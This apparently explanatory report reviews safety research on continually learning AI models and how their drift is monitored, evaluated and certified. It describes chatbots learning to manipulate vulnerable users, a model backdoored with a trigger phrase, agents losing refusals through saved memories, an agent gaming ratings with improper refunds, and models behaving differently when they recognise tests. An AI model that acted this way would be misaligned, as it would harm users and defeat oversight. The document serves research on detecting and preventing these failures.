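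Standard tests of flattery and toxicity mostly missed this behaviour. With 2% of users vulnerable, the chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's. The added safety data improved some scores without fixing the behaviour. Qi and colleagues had deliberately produced a similar effect by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that ended in three nonsense words and to refuse the rest. The model's answers received the highest harmfulness rating for 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests and 63.3% of those with the three words. In both cases, the model had learned to misbehave mainly in particular circumstances, which a general test doesn't reproduce.

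The simulated users are the weakest part of the manipulation study. The researchers decided how they would react, and some reactions were implausible. In one setting, users who took up a harmful habit on the chatbot's advice then had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that used real people, though with lower stakes. In that study, training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

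More recent experiments have measured how people respond to manipulation, without training a model on their responses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested people in the US, the UK and India on questions of policy, finance and health. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility depended on how a message was framed, with appeals to authority and emotion having the strongest effects. If susceptibility changes with the situation, the vulnerable 2% may be different people at different times, and a model could learn to recognise when someone is vulnerable as well as who is gullible.

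### Why safety examples helped in some studies and not in others

A small number of old examples kept refusals almost intact in *Unforgotten Safety*, but far more safety data barely helped in the manipulation study, most likely because the two problems have different causes. Training on school maths doesn't push a model to answer harmful requests, so a few old examples are enough to preserve its refusals. When users reward encouragement, every round of training pushes the model towards it. The model can satisfy both the safety data and the user feedback by refusing in situations like the safety examples and encouraging people in situations like the therapy sessions.

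Qi and colleagues' results fall in between. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the harmless instructions lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 22.1%, still four times the original 5.5%. The researchers could add only examples from a public collection, not the data OpenAI had used to align the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Alssum and colleagues could replay the data that had made their model safe. A company updating its own model could do the same, unlike a customer fine-tuning another company's model.

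### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow subject can make it misaligned in others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this in areas unrelated to programming after fine-tuning models on examples of insecure code. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this effect from the gradual loss of safety during an agent's ordinary work, because Betley and colleagues chose the insecure examples deliberately.

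Emergent misalignment also differs from forgetting safety training, which makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. A model with emergent misalignment acquires harmful tendencies that its training examples never demonstrated. Replaying refusals might not prevent this, and neither study of protective methods tested whether it does.

In other experiments, the effects of training spread in similar ways. Qi and colleagues wrote ten harmless examples in which the model took on a new, obedient identity and carried out instructions. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers rated most harmful to 87.3% of harmful requests. It had apparently learned a general rule of obedience. In the manipulation study, too, harmful habits learned in one setting often carried over to others.

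A coding agent that learns from users' reactions may be rewarded for some insecure code. It isn't known whether a small share of insecure code, mixed with plenty of good code, would affect the rest of the agent's behaviour.

### Agents that change without new weights

Some agents, which researchers call self-evolving, improve by saving notes, tools or procedures from their past work. Most don't learn continually in the sense used here, because their weights stay fixed, but their behaviour can still drift.

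Shao and colleagues added a memory to a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model. Over three rounds of software repairs, the agent wrote summaries of strategies that had worked. With these summaries in its prompt, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same direction of change in seven models with memories from harmless tasks only. On a web-browsing test, attack success rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also rose for every model on two other tests.

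To test whether the longer prompt alone had caused this, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate then stayed at 38%, which means the content of the memories was responsible. Memories of successful work describe how to do a task but rarely mention when to decline one. When the researchers added memories of refusals, attack success rose much less, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks. Replay similarly made a model refuse harmless prompts more often.

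A memory can also work like a reward signal. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent saved its actions along with users' ratings. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its rate of unsafe responses jumped. Cursor's engineers had to correct Composer's training reward when that reward led to similar shortcuts, but this agent wasn't being trained, so the same fix wasn't available.

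A tool that an agent saves from one job can create risks when the agent reuses it in another. For example, an agent might write a program that unpacks archive files, then later use it on a malicious archive that overwrites other files. In 25 tests of this kind, agents built on eight leading models behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average.

The studies differ on how quickly safety declines. When Shao and colleagues tested models that train themselves on tasks they invent, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. The refund agent changed suddenly after a single event. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, attack success rose quickly and then mostly levelled off, though it kept rising in some longer runs of more than 800 steps. Bach and colleagues rely on earlier work in which safety stayed stable under small changes to the weights, then collapsed once the changes passed a boundary. If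 different kinds of refusal collapse at different points, average safety could decline gradually even though each collapse is sudden, but none of these experiments tested that.

Repair should be easier when the weights are fixed, because an operator can delete a bad memory. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, also raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. But a bad memory may have shaped a tool or another memory before it is deleted. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair the affected tools and memories, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again.

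### How far the experiments are from live products

The tests of protective methods used open models with two to eight billion weights. Commercial models are much larger and have had more safety training, and companies can add filters around them. But size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Williams and colleagues also found manipulation in a model with 27 billion weights, and Bach and colleagues cite work in which larger models forgot more.

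The training sequences were also short. The models in *Unforgotten Safety* went through one further round of training, and those in the gradient study went through four. A product with a new checkpoint every five hours goes through four rounds in a day. Its updates are smaller and stay close to one subject, so each may do less harm. Over a year, small losses could still add up, cancel out or level off, and four rounds are too few to tell which.

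The kind of training also differs: the tests of the protective methods used fine-tuning on prepared answers, whereas Cursor uses reinforcement learning on its model's own answers. Those answers are already in the model's usual style, so the damage from unfamiliar short answers might be smaller, but flaws in the reward matter more. The manipulation study came closest to live training, but its users followed instructions written by the researchers. Real users complain, leave, change their minds and compare experiences. Testing with them would be expensive, and it would be hard to justify letting a chatbot learn to encourage drug use among people who might act on its advice.

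Most of these studies also measure safety as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, which is easy to count but misses other kinds of harm. A chatbot could refuse every request for a bomb while telling a lonely user to stop seeing friends. Harmful behavior can also be limited to a few users, as with the manipulative therapist chatbot, which gave sound advice to nearly everyone it spoke to.

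## Verifying alignment in a model that keeps learning

A safety evaluation applies to one version of a model. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that when a model keeps learning, its evaluations have a half-life, because each update takes it further from the version that evaluators tested. Suppose a government institute spends weeks testing how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. If the model learns from its users, the results will gradually stop applying to the version people are using.

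The computer scientist Yejin Choi made a similar point at Davos that month, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Machine learning students are taught to keep training and testing strictly apart, and a model that learns after release mixes them. Testing continuously doesn't remove the problem, because a product that trains on its conversations may also train on the evaluators' and could then learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

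### Three ways for an evaluation to expire

The Oxford essay describes three changes that could make the evaluation of its hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, out of date. The best supported is the erosion of refusals, since several laboratories have found that further training weakens them even when the data is harmless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell by 31 points with its reasoning switched off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and used only 35 requests, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. No company has published refusal rates over time for a product that learns from its users, so outsiders don't know how fast refusals erode in practice.

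CodeBot could also become more capable in ways nobody intended. For example, it might get better at exploiting software vulnerabilities by learning from conversations with security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. This is a reasonable conjecture, because training a model on a subject tends to improve it at that subject, but no one seems to have published a measurement yet of a dangerous skill growing this way in a live product.

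Finally, CodeBot might learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and Kaplan cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. But Kaplan also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that when reasoning models mentioned being tested, it had little effect on their behaviour. It is conjecture that a model would pick up this habit from ordinary users. It could also develop through selection. A company that puts every checkpoint through the same tests and releases only those that pass will, over hundreds of rounds, tend to keep versions that do well on those tests, however they behave elsewhere.

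### What has shipped since January

The Oxford essay said that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still far off. Transformer also said that frontier weights were frozen after release, but quoted Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas's prediction that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Two months later Cursor described Composer's five-hour training loop, but Composer specialises in programming.

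General models seem to have gained better memory instead. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which introduced a frontier model in October, promoted Active Memory, a feature that keeps track of what matters to the user. A system can do that without changing its weights. Engineers at Shopify, who built a learning loop for the company's assistant Sidekick, describe deployed frontier models as frozen, with improvements made to the prompts, examples and routing rules around them. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* explains that memory came first because developers can inspect a memory and undo it easily. Before they let a deployed model change its own weights, they need good answers about poisoned data, regression testing and rollback.

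The essay's claim therefore still appears to hold for general frontier models. Grok 4.5 is a possible exception, because xAI has not explained how it refines the model on new data. Whether a model learns in memory or in its weights could matter more later. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights could let a model form new abstractions, which would make it harder for evaluators to know in advance what to test.

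### Losses too small to notice

Suppose a product releases a new checkpoint every five hours, or 144 a month. If it starts by correctly refusing 99% of harmful requests and each checkpoint lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate after a month is 84.6%. Real losses might level off or cancel out, but a good test should still work if they accumulate.

An engineer who compares each checkpoint with the one before it has to detect a fall from 99% to 98.9%. The number of prompts that each version must answer is about

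$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates, and the *z* values depend on how often the engineer will accept a false alarm or a missed change. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, they are 1.645 and 0.842, and *n* is about 128,000. With a more affordable 2,000 prompts, the test would raise an alarm about 9% of the time, hardly more than the 5% for a model that hadn't changed at all.

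Repeating the test also produces false alarms. Even if the model never changed, 144 tests a month with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about seven false alarms, and engineers would probably start to ignore them. Keeping the monthly chance of any false alarm near 5% would require about 370,000 prompts per version for each test.

Giving both versions the same prompts helps because the engineer can concentrate on the answers that changed. But some answers change even when the model doesn't. Usama and Qadir found that processing requests in different batches flipped 0.3% to 1.0% of an unchanged model's decisions to refuse, which is several times the loss the engineer is looking for. If 0.7% of decisions flip at random, detecting one step still takes about 50,000 prompts.

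The test is much easier if the engineer compares each checkpoint with a fixed reference version that the company has fully evaluated.

| Checkpoints since the reference | Time | Fall in refusals | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 0.1 points | 128,000 |
| 10 | 2 days | 1 point | 1,800 |
| 50 | 10 days | 5 points | 160 |
| 144 | 30 days | 14.4 points | 40 |

With 2,000 prompts, the engineer would probably notice the fall after two days. The company can also measure the reference once with a very large sample, which cuts the total number of prompts needed for each later comparison by about half or more.

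Usama and Qadir tried both approaches on a sequence of four updates. They declared in advance which subjects each update was meant to affect, then measured how many answers changed on all other subjects. Even with anchoring, which trains the new version to match the old one's answers, 4.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers on those other subjects and 5.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's differed from the original after the fourth update. Adding up the limits for each step guaranteed only that these figures were below 12.0% and 17.6%. Comparing the final model directly with the original lowered the guaranteed limits to 5.2% and 6.8%.

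The combined limit on changed answers also gets looser with every update. If each update may change up to 5% of answers, the combined limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer rules anything out. A product that releases a new checkpoint every five hours would reach that point in about four days.

### What a fixed reference misses

A comparison with a fixed reference can't reveal a fault that the reference already had. It can also miss a large change in a small area. In one of Usama and Qadir's experiments, an anchored update meant to alter certain facts changed only 5.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's other answers overall, but about nine in ten answers about neighbouring facts that it should have left alone. A company would need separate tests for the subjects and groups of users it most wants to protect.

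The reference also becomes outdated, because after a year of improvements most differences from it will be intentional. The company will then want to evaluate a newer version fully and use that as the reference instead. If it does this every week and accepts a one-point drop each time, it can lose 52 points in a year without breaking its own rule. Statisticians call this bio-creep, after drug trials in which each new treatment may be slightly worse than the last. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) discusses the same problem in model updates. A company could avoid bio-creep by keeping the original reference for behaviour that should never get worse, such as refusing to help build a bomb, and using newer references for everything else.

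### A test with a known margin of error

To recognise drift, engineers first need to know how much a test's results vary when the model stays the same. For a test published in October 2026, Kaplan asked every model the same questions twice, so any difference between the two runs had to be noise. On questions about self-interest, the runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Only two of 40 comparisons suggested a real change, which is the number expected by chance at the 5% significance level.

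The instrument has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task requires, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question comes in six wordings. There are also 35 harmful requests, and another model classifies all the answers. The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that the instrument would notice 80% of the time:

$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

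The smallest change the instrument could reliably detect in self-interest was about 3 points on Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, and roughly 6.5 to 11 points on Llama or with reasoning off. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. In the example above, refusals would have been falling for three to seven weeks before the instrument could reliably detect the drop. Making the instrument twice as precise takes four times as many questions. A better judge would hardly help, because most of the noise comes from the models' own random variation.

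To check that the instrument could detect real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B. The second and third columns give the fall in acceptable answers about self-interest, compared with a version trained only on correct advice. The last two columns give the share of new medical questions that the model answered with harmful advice.

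| Harmful share of training answers | Fall, reasoning on | Fall, reasoning off | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful answers looked almost the same as one trained on good advice, but the same weights behaved far worse with reasoning off. At that share of harmful answers, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. A company that tests a model with long reasoning and later shortens the reasoning to save time could expose drift that its tests missed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off.

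An overall score can also hide drift in a single trait. In a preliminary run, the average over seven traits fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

Readings of the same model on different servers varied by up to 3 points. Engineers should therefore run the reference and the current version side by side, which requires keeping the reference's weights and software in working order. The same judge should grade both so that its biases mostly cancel out, even if the model is more capable than the judge. But a change that the judge can't recognise will still go unnoticed.

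Kaplan used two small open models and caused the drift deliberately, so the instrument is still unproven on a live product. Its questions also look like tests. Two AI judges gave them an average score of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. Drift was no smaller on the most test-like questions, but the instrument could still miss a model that hides its behaviour on purpose.

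### Limits on distance and triggers for re-evaluation

The Oxford essay proposes drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. If the model moved too far, the company would have to evaluate it again. The main difficulty with drift bounds is deciding what to measure.

Bach and colleagues describe a limit based on how easily changes to the weights make a model unsafe. Their measure, VISAGE, comes from earlier work. It shifts the weights in 100 random directions and averages how safe the model remains, so a higher score means more room for error. A limit on drift from the original model would be

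$$\text{VISAGE}(\theta_0) - \text{VISAGE}(\theta_t) \le \delta$$

where *θ*₀ is the original weights, *θ*ₜ the current ones and *δ* the largest acceptable fall. Qwen2.5-7B started at 78.5. After harmless fine-tuning it scored 65.5, 57.0 or 48.8, depending on which examples the researchers had chosen, and the versions with lower scores also gave in to more harmful requests. Bach and colleagues did not enforce the limit during training, because the score is expensive to calculate and training can't optimise it directly. If safety collapses abruptly at some boundary, as they believe, a company would also need to set the limit well short of it.

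Measuring answers takes less work. Usama and Qadir compared 256 trained variants with the models they came from. KL divergence, which measures how much two versions' probabilities differ, closely tracked how many answers changed outside the intended subject (rank correlation of 0.94). They also used it to estimate an upper limit on those changes before the formal test. Of 99 variants with an estimate below 10%, 93 changed fewer than 5% of the answers. A company could screen every checkpoint this way without anyone grading the answers. But the experiments used mostly multiple-choice questions, and the method can't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones.

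*RADE* proposes, but doesn't test, a drift statistic *D* that counts changes in the type of outcome between consecutive versions, so it has the weakness described above. If each checkpoint turns one refusal in 1,000 into an answer, *D* is 0.001 every time and never looks alarming, but measured against a fixed reference it would reach 0.144 in a month. If random variation matched what Usama and Qadir found, it would also produce a *D* of 0.003 to 0.010 on refusals, so a small value means little without a test of an unchanged model.

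Once a model crosses a limit, someone has to decide what to do. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes a rule that keeps the current version unless the new one passes a test on every important group of cases. If engineers repair a version that failed, they need new test data, because they have already learned from the old data. When updates are frequent, the current version may have drifted too, so the company should also be able to return to the reference version.

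*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a system that responds to alarms by choosing among actions with different costs, and takes protective action immediately if a safety limit is broken. Its tests used images, so they don't show how well this would work for a chatbot. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies a cycle of audits, release checks and repairs to a safety filter for language models. The new kinds of harm in its tests were simulated, and some verdicts could change when the evaluation set got larger. Verdicts near any threshold could change in the same way, so a company could require a second, larger test before it acts on a close result.

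### Tests that can run every few hours

Ordinary tests become unreliable when engineers keep checking the results. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this with a form of betting. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1. The reference and the current version answer each prompt, a program scores both answers for something like toxicity, and a small neural network bets on how the scores will differ. After each prompt, the stake becomes

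$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where *b* and *b*′ are the two scores and *φ* is the network's bet. The tolerance *ε* works like a fee on every bet, so that small, acceptable changes don't pay. If the model has stayed within the tolerance, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The test raises an alarm at that point. If the bets gain 1% per prompt, this takes about 300 prompts.

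Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and compared ten checkpoints of each with the original. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least changed checkpoints almost 80% of the time with up to 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5%. In principle, an engineer could carry one stake across all 144 checkpoints in a month, which would limit the risk of a false alarm during that month to 5%. The researchers tested only fixed pairs of models, so it isn't clear how quickly this approach would detect a slow decline.

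Other methods approve updates instead of raising alarms, and these have to control the risk of approving a bad one. Usama and Qadir give the test for update number *t* a risk of

$$\alpha_t = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

These risks add up to *α* however many updates follow. With *α* at 5%, the risk is 3% for the first update and about 1.5 in a million for the 144th. If no answers change, approving the 144th update at a 5% limit still takes only about 390 samples, compared with 170 for the first.

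Balachandran's method reduces the amount of human grading needed. If two versions give different predictions on 1% of requests, their accuracy can't differ by more than one percentage point, so people need to grade only the disagreements. In replayed tests, the method needed a median of 327 graded answers, compared with 2,906 for random sampling. Of the harmless updates, 56% needed no grading. The guarantee covers tasks with definite answers, such as classification, but not open-ended conversation.

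Once a test set has been used too often to choose between checkpoints, better statistics can't make its scores reliable again. Suppose ten equally safe checkpoints each refuse 95% of harmful requests. If a company tests them on 500 prompts and releases the one with the highest score, that checkpoint will appear about 1.5 percentage points safer than it is. If the company repeats this every few hours with the same prompts, it gradually selects for models that do well on those particular prompts, whether or not they are safer.

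Hidden test sets help because a company can't train on questions it has never seen. But sending those questions to a live product reveals them, so testers need to replace them regularly. *RADE* recommends using both a permanent set and a fresh one. Fresh questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which could look like drift. To tell the difference, testers can put the same new questions to a fixed reference and compare the two scores.

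### Logs and separate components

The Oxford essay also proposes detailed logs of what a model has learned from use. A useful log would record the data and reward settings behind each update and identify the checkpoint it produced. If a fault appeared suddenly during the month, engineers with all 144 checkpoints could find the faulty update in at most eight tests by testing the middle checkpoint, then repeating the process in the half that contained the change. This wouldn't work for a gradual decline, because no single update would have caused it.

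Logs can record which data was used to update a model's weights, but even better record-keeping can't show what the model learned from that data. A thousand accepted code suggestions could each look harmless but together teach the model a bad habit. Keeping the conversations for later investigation also creates a privacy risk, especially if users ask the company to delete them.

Another proposal is to separate the parts of a system that keep it safe from the parts that learn. Today's models have no such division. *RADE* suggests keeping recent facts and preferences in a memory outside the model. The weights would be updated less often, only to learn stable patterns and only after regression tests. This would mean fewer risky updates, though agents with fixed weights have also become less safe after building up memories of their work.

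Some researchers are trying to build the separation into the model. Transformer describes two attempts. In Google's Titans, a small memory module updates its weights during use while the main model stays frozen. In Nested Learning, some layers change quickly and others slowly. The model that demonstrated Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, warned that systems with several learning parts become hard to control because it is difficult to know which part caused a mistake.

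Freezing the safety component doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studies filters that detect toxic text from a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. When the language model changes, its embeddings shift, and a filter trained on the old ones can fail badly. The study simulated these shifts by adding noise or rotating the embeddings, so real updates may do less damage. A filter that reads the text itself avoids this problem but can't use information from inside the model.

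### Checks inside the model

The Oxford essay compares today's evaluations to a driving test for a car that keeps rebuilding its engine, and proposes checking the model's internal features instead. If researchers knew which features made a model refuse requests, they could check them after every update, perhaps before the model's behaviour changed.

Kaplan's results partly support this idea. An internal measure of power-seeking in Qwen3.5-9B moved steadily as the share of harmful training data grew. When 75% of the data was harmful, the measure had moved 71% of the way to its value in the version trained only on harmful data, although the model's answers with reasoning on had barely changed. The measure would have alerted an engineer to a problem that those answers would not have revealed.

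But it would also have raised an alarm after harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the additional shift from harmful advice, without making the model's behaviour on self-interest any worse. On some traits, two training runs with the same data could differ by around 20% of the full shift. To interpret a reading, an engineer needs a comparison model with the same amount of harmless training, which would be expensive to produce every five hours. It is also unclear whether a feature identified in January would still have the same role after a thousand updates. Regulators and outside researchers can't take these readings unless the company gives them access to the weights.

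### Certification that can expire

Continuous certification would make approval depend on a model's current results. The Oxford essay suggests giving regulators a live view of a model's behaviour and stating how long each evaluation should remain valid. A certificate might expire after 30 days, or sooner if the refusal rate fell two points below the reference. Planned-change rules for medical software already let a maker agree limits before updating, but nobody appears to have tried continuous certification on a general chatbot.

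This would combine several of the measures above, so it would share their weaknesses. A regulator who watched only the company's own tests would miss whatever those tests missed. Outside auditors could keep some of the test questions secret and send them through ordinary accounts, so that the company couldn't give those questions special treatment. But the auditors would need a secure copy of the reference, the right to test it, and enough staff to investigate each alarm before later checkpoints replaced the one that caused it.

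### The case for frequent updates

Freezing a model also has risks. A frozen coding assistant may keep recommending a library after someone finds a security hole in it. If an attacker finds a way around the assistant's refusals, the weakness stays in the weights until the next release. A company with a working five-hour update loop could start training against the attack the same day. It would also have made fewer changes since the last good version, so it could find the cause of a new fault more easily and lose less by rolling back.

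If a frozen model has a serious fault, its users are exposed to it until the next release, say 60 days later. A model that learns continually might fix that fault within a day but acquire a new one every week, each lasting two days. Its users would be exposed to a fault for about 18 of the 60 days, so it would be safer than the frozen model if the faults were equally harmful. But if engineers took a month to notice each new fault, several would be active at once for much of the time, and the frozen model would be safer.

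A company can update different parts of its system at different speeds. It can repair an urgent fault within hours by changing a filter or the system prompt, and correct an outdated fact through document retrieval. It can leave the weights unchanged until it has tested the new version against the reference, with reasoning both on and off. Composer's loop is harder to slow down because each round of training needs reactions to the latest checkpoint. Cursor could still limit how far the weights move between full evaluations and pause the loop when they reach that limit.
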